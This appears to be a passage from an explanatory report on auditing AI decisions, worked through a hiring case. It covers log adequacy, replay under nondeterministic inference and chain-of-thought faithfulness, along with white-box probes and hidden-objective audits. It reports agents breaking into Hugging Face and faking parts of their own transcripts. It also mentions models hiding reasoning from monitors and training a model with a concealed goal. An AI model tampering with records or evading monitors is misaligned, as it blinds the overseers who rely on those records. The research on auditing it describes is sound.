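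People don't always agree on the decisive step either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts independently label 220 failed runs. Before the experts discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Definitions of the decisive step also differ. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if someone there had the job of catching the error and missed it. Suppose the comment about career gaps wrongly lowered the applicant's score. Deng and colleagues' definition would place the decisive step at 10:42, when the system retrieved the comment and scored the application. Chen and colleagues' definition would place it at 10:55:30, when the recruiter approved the rejection.

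These experiments also show which fields are worth keeping. When Chen and colleagues gave their software the complete trace, it found the right step in about 30% of cases. Accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs to each agent, and to 17% without the description of the system as well. They also estimate that a developer who saw only the agents' outputs couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When cases.

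Zhu and Pu (2026) removed fields more systematically in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They built 108 pairs of faulty runs. In each run, one component chooses a reference to the wrong record, and another component updates that record several steps later. The two runs in a pair differ only in where the bad reference entered, and five language models had to find that point.

With the full trace, the models found the origin of a failure between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The models could still tell almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. When Zhu and Pu instead removed only the content of the components' decisions, every model scored zero. Without that content, the two runs in each pair leave identical records, so no method could do better than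 guessing.

An auditor who gives such a log to a language model may still get a definite answer. Zhu and Pu showed the models these ambiguous records and let them reply that the evidence was insufficient. Telling the models to check the evidence first made three of them more cautious, but the other two still named a single origin every time. The faults were artificial and all of one type, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but identical records would be a problem in any system.

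The hiring case is harder in one respect. These benchmarks all start from a known failure, but in the hiring case nobody has yet established that a score of 41 was wrong.

### Intact records and legal questions

A log can be detailed enough for an engineer and still not settle a regulator's question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a test, which he calls evidentiary adequacy, for yes-or-no findings about particular events. A record can support such a finding only if it contains both a label that connects the events to the relevant legal category and the relation between events on which the answer depends. The report works through four questions:

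| Question | What a bare action log shows | What else the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | An agent sent something | Whether the content was protected and the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action went ahead | Who had authority to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message drew on the file |
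| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent used it | Who granted it, for what, and whether anyone had withdrawn it |

In the table, a question is answerable from a record if some procedure can reliably get the right answer using only that record. No procedure can do this when two situations with different answers would leave the same record, as in the pairs that Zhu and Pu built.

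The firm's trace includes the line "recruiter approves rejection". Even in a tamper-evident log, that line would not show whether the recruiter had authority to overrule the score, or whether the firm had already sent the rejection email at 10:43. A firm with real human review could have the same logs as one whose approval button does nothing. Janssen argues that a bare log might therefore satisfy part of the EU AI Act's logging duty without being evidence that the human oversight required elsewhere in the Act was possible.

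Janssen claims only that labels and relations are necessary, so a record with both can still be incomplete or false. The criterion does not cover statistical properties such as fairness, so it applies to the August rejection but not to the bias ratio.

The proposal has not yet been tested. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one using a bare log, one using a log that also shows where information came from, and one using a fully labelled record. If the panel with the bare log did as well as the panel with the labelled record, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

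Labels can also be wrong, because whoever writes the logging software has to decide in advance what counts as protected data. An auditor can correct a bad label only if the firm has kept the original text, which is a reason to keep more than the labels.

### Reasons not to log everything

The simplest policy would be to log everything. In August, nobody at the firm knew what a regulator would ask in November, and *Auditable Agents* points out that later analysis cannot recover a field that the software never captured and that left no trace elsewhere.

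But a full record of application 5512 would contain a lot of private information. It would include the applicant's career history and, if the firm saved the CV as submitted, the photo and birth date that the filter was supposed to remove. It would also include recruiters' remarks about other candidates, who have nothing to do with the complaint. And it would show how long each recruiter spent on each decision, which a manager could use to monitor staff.

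Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that rich logs can expose such material to developers and auditors who don't need it. They call for limits on what the records can be used for, who can see them and how long the organisation keeps them. They also suggest giving different people different views of the same record. The regulator might see the full comments, while the applicant sees that the system consulted three comments and what they said about career gaps, without the names. Both views would carry the number 7731, so anyone could match them to the same record.

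More logging doesn't necessarily help the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents on AI agents and related governance. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action, and only one a way to challenge it. The systems may have controls that these documents don't mention, and one person did most of the coding of the documents. Still, the hiring example has the same gap, since the applicant has never seen the number 7731. The firm could print it in the rejection email, along with an address for complaints.

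Retention has a cost, which depends partly on how the firm stores its logs. An agent often sends the model everything that has happened so far at each step. Suppose a task has 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. Saving the whole input every time would take

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 200) = 40.2 \text{ million tokens}$$

Saving each new piece once, with pointers to the earlier ones, would take 400,000. The hiring system makes one short call per application, so its records would cost little to store. Securing them, answering requests for them and paying someone to read them would cost more.

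Extra entries may also become less and less useful if the log grows without gaining labels or relations. Janssen predicts this, although nobody has tested it. The result on missing fields is consistent with the prediction. If the log has no field for what the recruiter saw, recording another 10,000 approvals won't reveal it. A firm would do better to start from the questions it expects and check that the log has the fields to answer them.

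Ren and colleagues note that US broker-dealers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep a trail from which they can recreate the originals. But neither that rule nor the EU AI Act makes clear whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning.

It makes sense for a firm to record more than it plans to keep, because it can delete a field later but can't recover one it never recorded. The hiring firm could save the full record for six months, the minimum for logs under the AI Act, and longer if someone complains. It could then delete the CV and the text of the comments but keep the times, version numbers, approvals and a hash of each deleted text. If the applicant later produced the original file, an auditor could use the hash to check whether it was the one the firm received.

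Hashing doesn't remove every privacy risk, because anyone can work out a hashed birth date by trying all possible dates. *Auditable Agents* recommends hashing and redaction among other measures, but it doesn't establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. Once the firm has deleted the text, it can't run the application through the system again unless someone else kept a copy.

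## Running a past decision again

Suppose the hiring firm kept everything it sent to M-1 on 20 August, and the regulator asks it to put application 5512 through the system again. The regulator can't safely treat a second rejection as confirming the record, or a different result as casting doubt on it, without knowing how closely the second run matches the first and how much the system's answers vary when nothing has changed.

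### Who can keep what

An exact replay needs every term in the formula from the first section: the input, weights, configuration, stored state and random draws. It also needs whatever the system's tools fetched from outside. A firm that rents its model can keep only some of these.

| Needed for replay | The hiring firm can keep | Only the provider can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The CV as sent to M-1 | Nothing |
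| Weights | Nothing | The weights |
| Configuration | Prompt, filter, settings, tool definitions | Serving software, chips, the provider's own filters |
| Stored state | A dated copy of the recruiters' comments | Any memory the provider runs |
| Outside data | The vacancy description as fetched that day | Results from the provider's own tools, such as web search |
| Randomness | The seed, if the provider accepts one | The state of its random number generator |

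The weights are usually the biggest problem. A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can store it cheaply, since 235 billion parameters at two bytes each take up about 470 gigabytes. Keeping the model loaded on chips in case someone wants a replay costs far more. A provider may well store a retired model's weights, but its customers can use them only if it serves the model again, preferably on the old software. A large customer could ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep each version for as long as the customer keeps its logs, and to rerun requests on demand.

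A seed is a number that determines a program's random draws. OpenAI introduced one for its models along with a "fingerprint", a code in each response that identifies the backend configuration. OpenAI says in its documentation that if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, warns that even then some variation is not uncommon.

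These controls may be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that one of the company's interfaces marks the seed as deprecated and a newer one lacks it. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

### Why identical requests get different answers

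Hosted models often give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of zero, when a model always picks the most probable next token and so should repeat its answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this to the way servers add numbers.

1. **Computers round.** They store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 needs a fourth.
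2. **Rounding makes the order matter.** Add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right, and each 4 disappears, leaving 1,000. Add them in pairs, and the second pair makes 8, so the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.
3. **The batch size affects the order.** A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. With one request, it may split a long sum between processors, which amounts to adding in pairs. With many requests, it may give each processor a whole sum to add from left to right.
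4. **Other customers affect the batch size.** It depends on how busy the server is, which the hiring firm can neither see nor control.
5. **A near-tie turns a rounding error into a different word.** The error is usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which comes first, and the model then continues from a different text.

A replayed request can give a different output because the server processes it in a batch with other customers' requests. The calculation is repeatable if the whole batch is the same, but a customer can repeat only their own request. Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time, which shows that the common explanation, chance in which processor finishes first, is mostly wrong. A different type of chip or a new software version can also change the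 order in which numbers are added, so a replay on newer hardware may differ even when no other customers are using the server.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

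The company fixed this by rewriting the server's basic calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### The cost of repeatable answers

In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first repeatable version and 42 seconds on an improved one.

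The slowdown can be larger and affect other customers. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a server handling 11 requests at once. It normally produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 if a single request needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower calculations. Their alternative generates tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in blocks of fixed size and redoes any that don't match. This adds computation only for requests that need repeatable answers, such as those for an audit.

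*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant serving cut output by up to 74%. The paper's alternative processes each prompt alone, then fills every later batch to the same size with dummy entries. This raised output by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant serving, but it works best on a busy server, where few entries are dummies.

Software that vendors call deterministic may not be fully so. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires the same prompt and random state to give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token, however the server schedules the work. The researchers tested the repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four setups passed every comparison with a Llama model, but all four failed some with a Gemma model. In the 90 Gemma comparisons that varied how the server split up a long prompt, vLLM's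 output never matched. The researchers' own program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes and runs on only one chip.

None of this work guarantees the same answer on different hardware. It also wouldn't help with the August rejection unless M-1's provider was already using such software then. If the provider installed it in November, 20 replays with the same seed would all give the same answer, but that answer could still differ from the one in August. A careless auditor might then take the agreement among the replays as proof that the log was wrong.

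### Agents and their surroundings

A replay can go wrong in more ways when the system is an agent. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, point out that an agent's tools read websites and databases that may have changed since the original run, and that retries can change how many times a step runs. Replay is harder still when several agents interact, because each has its own model and memory, and a slightly different message from one can change what another does.

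One way to rerun a past decision is to replay recorded responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that stores every response from the model and the tools under a hash of the request that produced it. During a replay, the software returns the stored response whenever the same request comes up. This can reproduce the run exactly, but it can't show what the model would do if asked again, because the replay doesn't call the model.

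Chawla and Koul's method lets an engineer choose which steps to play back and which to run live. In one of their six test cases, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The engineer plays back the agent's faulty order and runs a corrected trading tool live to check that it blocks the sale. The method gave the right verdict in all six cases, although the researchers wrote the cases themselves and used simulated models. For application 5512, the regulator would instead want to play back the recorded comments and vacancy description and run M-1 live.

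Playback can fail if the agent makes a request that isn't in the log. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, notes that a fixed list of recorded responses isn't enough, and that the tester needs a rule for requests that match none of them. In August the system searched its memory for "career gap". If a replay searches for "employment break" instead, the log contains no result for that search, and the firm needs the whole memory as it stood on 20 August to produce one.

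Few memory systems can supply that. *Always-On Agents* reviewed 435 works and found that they concentrate on storing and retrieving information, with less attention to governing or recovering it. The survey considers each memory entry's provenance (where and when it originated, and what processing produced it) and whether someone can undo the entry and its effects. It calls rollback, the ability to return to an earlier state, "the rarest capability". Summarising is particularly risky because it can drop a date or an identifier that someone later needs. Suppose that in September the hiring firm's software condensed its 655 comments into a page of advice, including "be cautious about career gaps". The page might work just as well for scoring, but nobody could recover the August memory from it.

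### How often agents repeat themselves

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details sent to them scored 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final written answers matched exactly. Most of the models are now old, and they ran at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets them choose words partly at random, so much of this variation was deliberate.

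*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 invented financial cases, running each case three times per model. On average, 94% to 95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, meaning the tools used, the details sent to them and the results returned. The lowest possible figure with three runs is 33%, so the paths varied a great deal. In one case, Sonnet reached the same decision every time using the same four tools in the same order, but in one run it worded a search differently and missed a record of 50 similar cases.

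The rate at which a system repeats its decisions depends on the number of replays. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs all agree with probability $0.9^3 + 0.1^3$, or 73%, and eight runs all agree with probability 43%. A vendor who reports that its system "repeated its decision in 73% of cases" should therefore say how many times it ran each case.

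Agreement between runs also doesn't show that the logs are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 runs, and the records still agreed perfectly because each was missing the same entry.

### Twenty replays of the August application

Suppose the firm replays application 5512 in November, sending M-1 20 separate requests over several days. Each request uses the same CV, the prompt of 10 June, the three comments and the vacancy description, with randomness at 0.2 as before. The system rejects the application 14 times and advances it 6 times.

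With 14 rejections in 20 replays, the best estimate of the rejection probability is 0.7. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.88. If the true probability were 0.46, 20 replays would produce 14 or more rejections only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.88, they would produce 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes 0.5, so the firm can't be confident that the system rejects this application more often than not. With 70 rejections in 100 replays, the interval would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.79.

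The replays do show that the system, as replayed, does not always give the same result for this application. Two people with identical CVs could get different results, which is itself a finding if the firm has told applicants that it treats similar cases the same way.

The replays provide much less evidence about what happened on 20 August. The log already records a rejection, which would be unsurprising whether its probability was 0.7 or 0.3. The replays also don't show that the rejection was right. They were run on M-1 as the provider served it in November. If the provider changed something in September, the probability of rejection in August may have been quite different, and more replays would only measure the November system more precisely.

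The scores can provide slight evidence of such a change. Suppose the cut-off is 50, the original score was 41, and the 20 replayed scores all fall between 44 and 57. If nothing had changed, each of the 21 scores would be equally likely to be the lowest (ignoring ties), so the original would be the lowest about one time in 21. That is a reason to look for a change, or for an input missing from the log. The reason would be stronger if none of the 20 replays had ended in rejection, because the upper limit on the rejection probability would then be about 0.17.

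### Changing one fact

Replays are more useful for comparisons. The applicant's CV shows a career gap, and one of the three comments was about such gaps. To test whether the gap matters, the firm edits a copy of the CV to close it, keeping the same jobs and the length of each. It changes nothing else and runs the copy 20 times. Suppose the system now rejects it six times.

The rejection rate fell from 0.7 to 0.3. If the gap made no difference, a change this large in either direction would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time, so the gap probably matters to the system as replayed. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.68 for the fall. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more runs, about 160 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.70 to 0.55. The edit also moves the applicant's earlier jobs closer to the present, so part of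 the fall could be due to their experience appearing more recent.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's run. The method changes one step, lets the agent continue from there many times, and compares the outcomes with those of the original version. Shah warns against testing causes only one at a time, because two may work together. The firm could therefore also remove the comment about career gaps, with and without the gap in the CV:

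| Rejections in 20 replays | CV with gap | CV without gap |
|---|---|---|
| Comment included | 14 | 6 |
| Comment removed | 7 | 6 |

Closing the gap alone prevents eight rejections, and removing the comment alone prevents seven. These effects add up to 15, more than the 14 rejections that occurred, but making both changes prevents only eight. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, which averages each cause's effect over every order of removing the causes. Closing the gap prevents eight rejections if it comes first and one if it comes second, an average of 4.5. Removing the comment prevents seven if it comes first and none if it comes second, an average of 3.5. The two averages add up to the eight rejections that both changes prevent together. The pattern suggests that the gap hurts the applicant mainly because of the comment, although 20 replays of each combination are too few to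 be sure.

Even a precise result wouldn't show whether the gap caused this applicant's rejection. If the rejection rates are exactly 0.7 with the gap and 0.3 without it, at most six of every 14 rejections with the gap would still have happened without it. The gap therefore made the difference in at least eight, but the rates don't show whether the August rejection was one of them. To find out, the firm would need to rerun the edited CV with the random draws from August, on the same weights and a fully repeatable server. Shah notes that reusing random draws is hard once the texts diverge, since the same draw may then apply to a different choice of words.

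### Whether a decision has to repeat

Some people think that a system whose decisions don't repeat can't be properly audited. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses how to help struggling students, for example with a call from a tutor or a reminder. Its last step is a fixed calculation that always picks the same action for the same inputs. The paper argues that this gives a complete and reproducible audit trail, which random sampling can't. Ren and colleagues point out that when a replay of another kind of system gives a different answer, the auditor can't tell whether the cause is chance, a new model version or a changed input. A firm could then use chance as an excuse for any replay that doesn't match its log.

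The opposing view is that when a system works partly by chance, an auditor should measure the distribution of its outcomes. Shah's method reports how often replayed actions match the originals. Overall scores can also vary much less than single answers. In *MemCode* (2026), the overall scores from six runs of the same 1,540-question test at temperature zero differed by at most 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions.

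The second view seems right for rates, such as those in the four-fifths criterion, because an auditor can estimate them without reproducing any single decision. A repeatable system can also show the same bias every time. Qin and colleagues make a similar point with a program that outputs only zeros, which would meet their definition perfectly.

The first view is stronger for individual decisions. A rejection probability of 0.7 is good evidence of how the system treats this application, but poor evidence of why it rejected the applicant on a particular occasion. If a law or contract requires the firm to reproduce each decision exactly, a distribution is not enough, and the firm should use a system with a fixed final step or pay for repeatable serving.

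Both views depend on replaying the decision on the right system. More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance, but they can't correct for weights or serving software that the provider has replaced. Ren and colleagues suggest that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why they differ. The hiring firm could do this every month while the system is still available. It could also replay any disputed application as soon as the complaint arrives, instead of waiting more than two months, as it had by November.

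## What records reveal about the state behind an output

The replays of application 5512 can show that closing the career gap changes how often the system rejects it, but not what M-1 computed to produce a score. That computation, the model's internal state, is the second thing an applicant might mean by asking why. To describe it from logs, an auditor has to infer it from its results, and different computations can produce the same results.

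### Two rules, one record

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the hiring system follows a single fixed rule and that five people applied for vacancy 88. The filter removed their birth dates, but their CVs still show when they graduated. An auditor has two guesses about the rule:

- Rule A rejects anyone with less than two years of relevant work in the past five. Assume that the law allows this.
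- Rule B rejects anyone who graduated before 1990, which is a stand-in for age.

| Application | Relevant work in past five years | Graduated | Rule A | Rule B | Logged decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5508 | 5 years | 2011 | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 5509 | 4 years | 1997 | Advance | Advance | Advance |
| 5510 | None | 1985 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5511 | 3 years | 2016 | Advance | Advance | Advance |
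| 5512 | 1 year | 1988 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Next applicant | 5 years | 1986 | **Advance** | **Reject** | None yet |

Two rules can both fit every logged decision but give different results for the next applicant. A log ten times as long wouldn't show which rule the system uses if the same people kept failing both.

The auditor can easily tell these two rules apart by changing only the graduation year on application 5512, from 1988 to 2008. Rule A would still reject the application, while Rule B would advance it. Rules that the auditor hasn't thought of are harder to test for. Suppose a CV consisted of ten yes-or-no facts, so that there were $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible CVs. If the log covered 1,000 of them, a rule could still reject or advance each of the other 24, so $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, different rules would fit the log perfectly.

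Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that future applicants will resemble the ones tested, and it fails when someone sends in an unusual CV.

Real models can also give the same answers for different reasons. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, and they judge their success partly by whether it gets questions on the subject wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons, the small units that make up the network, in such models. They found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A log of wrong answers would look the same whether the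 knowledge was hidden or removed.

### Whether written reasoning closes the gap

The trace for application 5512 includes M-1's written reasoning, "little recent experience". This fits Rule A. If it is a true account of how M-1 arrived at 41, the regulator has an answer. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer.

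Checking whether M-1 wrote the score before the reason requires no research. A language model writes one token at a time, and a later token can't affect an earlier one, so if the score came first, the reason played no part in it. The firm's trace doesn't show the order, but the full text of the response would.

Reasoning that comes before the answer can still mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways this happens, each of which needs its own test:

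- The model has in effect settled on an answer already, and the text is a plausible justification. Testers plant something that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs to write something in order to compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Testers alter or delete parts of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as it should.
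- The exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Testers paraphrase the reasoning, and a drop in performance suggests that the wording was doing hidden work.

Most of the published figures come from the first kind of test. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports an early version. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

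Those models reasoned in writing only when someone asked them to. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it by default, and Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The tester asks a question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the range from the same study as 1–20%, which probably refers to particular kinds of hint rather than the average.

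Other researchers have run similar tests on DeepSeek-R1 and got quite different rates:

| Test | Share of influenced answers in which R1 acknowledged the influence |
|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, January 2025 | 59% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| *Lie to Me*, March 2026 | 74.8% |

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also tested a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. It acknowledged the influence only 7% of the time, so the training seems to help. *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests three reasons its figure is so much higher than Anthropic's: its hints were more explicit, it counted more kinds of remark as an acknowledgement, and the hosted model may have changed since Anthropic tested it.

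What counts as an acknowledgement would matter a great deal in the hiring example. The replays suggested that the career gap raises the chance of rejection, mainly because of a recruiter's comment. A lenient judge might accept "little recent experience" as a reference to the gap, while a strict one would mark the reasoning as a failure because it doesn't mention the gap itself or the comment.

Disclosure rates vary between models as well as between tests. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 test by Young of 12 open-weight models, which acknowledged a hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it had influenced. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Even the model with the highest rate gave no sign of the influence in about one in ten of these answers. The testers also knew what to look for because they had planted the hints, but nobody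 planted one in application 5512.

### The case for written reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning reply that hint tests are too easy. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has no need to write the hint down. On a hard problem, it may have to write out its steps to solve it, and a reader can then follow them.

There is decent evidence that a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is doing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that models could learn to hide what they were doing, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people. METR argued in a post the same year that written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. OpenAI has said that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted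 its security team more than a day before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running.

Davies and Bearman also cite work by Mayne and colleagues, who tested 18 frontier models and found that the models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. Predictive value is a useful standard because an auditor can apply it without looking inside the model. The explanation "little recent experience" implies that M-1 will raise the score if the applicant has two more years of recent work, and that changing the graduation year will make no difference. The firm could test both predictions on a few hundred CVs. If they hold, the explanation has some value even if nobody knows how M-1 arrived at it.

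The defence works less well for the hiring system than for a long research task, because scoring a short CV may not require written steps. The firm could test this by rescoring 1,000 old applications with M-1's reasoning switched off. If 970 decisions stayed the same, and the usual variation between runs couldn't account for that many matches, M-1 evidently doesn't need the written steps for most of them.

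 The written reason would then be weak evidence of how M-1 reached a score.

Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that the range of tasks the model can do without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Lindsey (2026) reports a similar gain for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but still finds the model's reasoning legible and informative.

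An auditor may not have the model's full reasoning. Providers often return only a summary, partly to keep competitors from training their own models on the full text. If M-1's provider does this, the firm's log holds a paraphrase of M-1's account of its reasoning. Davies and Bearman want developers to give the full text to qualified outsiders, as some did in a pilot with METR.

An agent with enough access might also tamper with the record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the Hugging Face incident, which two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research studied at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts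 METR evaluated.

### What access to weights and activations adds

If the text isn't enough, an auditor can ask to look at the model. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, where the auditor can also examine and alter the weights and activations (the numbers a model computes between reading a text and writing the next token). They also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

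They argue against relying on outputs alone for four reasons. The auditor chooses the inputs, so the results reflect what the auditor thought to try. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing its flaws. And common methods that explain a decision by varying the input and watching the output can misidentify the cause.

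White-box access gives auditors evidence from inside the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without this access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to suit the user's politics.

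In the hiring example, the auditor would train a probe to guess an applicant's age group. It would be reassuring if the probe failed, provided it was good enough to find the information if it was there. But the probe would probably succeed, since M-1 reads the graduation year. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that traits such as a user's gender or occupation show up in a model's activations when the context reveals them. The model may still not use them, just as a recruiter may notice that an applicant is about sixty and ignore it.

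To find out whether M-1 uses the information, the auditor can remove it and see what happens. Let $h$ be an activation and $u$ a direction of length 1 that tracks age. The auditor replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

which takes out the part of $h$ that lies along $u$, and then lets the model finish. If older applicants' scores rise, and removing random directions has no such effect, the age signal was probably lowering them. Anthropic used random directions as a control in this way when it weakened the signals linked to test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method has a blind spot, because a model may represent age in more than one way, and the auditor may remove only one of them.

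### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise that compared different levels of access to a model. The researchers trained the model to pursue a concealed goal, which was to please the automated grader used in its training, even where the grader was known to be mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

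This is good evidence that access helps, but the restricted group had only one team, so it can't show how much. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that in its earlier experiments, the tools for reading activations worked by leading the auditor back to the relevant training data. An auditor who has the weights but not the data might therefore do much worse.

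Anthropic tested whether an automated auditor could name a model's hidden motive without seeing the training data. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time with older tools and 12% to 15% of the time with a new tool that turns the model's activations into text.

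That is a large improvement, but a search that succeeds 15% of the time says little when it finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that the search never raises a false alarm. After one fruitless search, the chance is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.85}{0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5} \approx 0.46$$

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that the researchers had altered on purpose. The method requires both versions of the model, so it would suit a firm that retrains an open-weight model but not the hiring firm, which rents M-1 and has neither version.

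Casper and colleagues suggest that a provider could give auditors access without handing over the weights, by letting them run their tools through a controlled interface or work on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Either way, the provider has to agree, and the hiring firm can't agree on its behalf.

### How far the reading tools have come

Anthropic's new tool, the natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a passage of text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone:

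$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, so a passage that leaves out something important should make the activation harder to rebuild. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, the passages helped researchers find the training data responsible.

The passages can also be wrong. One referred to the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text the model had read. An auditor can catch such mistakes by checking the text, but mistakes about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across passages and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, which limits how many activations an auditor can practically read. At 300 tokens per activation,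 reading one activation for every token of a 3,000-token request would take 900,000 tokens.

If the tool produced "older candidate, probably close to retirement" for application 5512, the regulator would have good reason to change the graduation year and replay the application, but shouldn't treat the passage as a finding of age discrimination.

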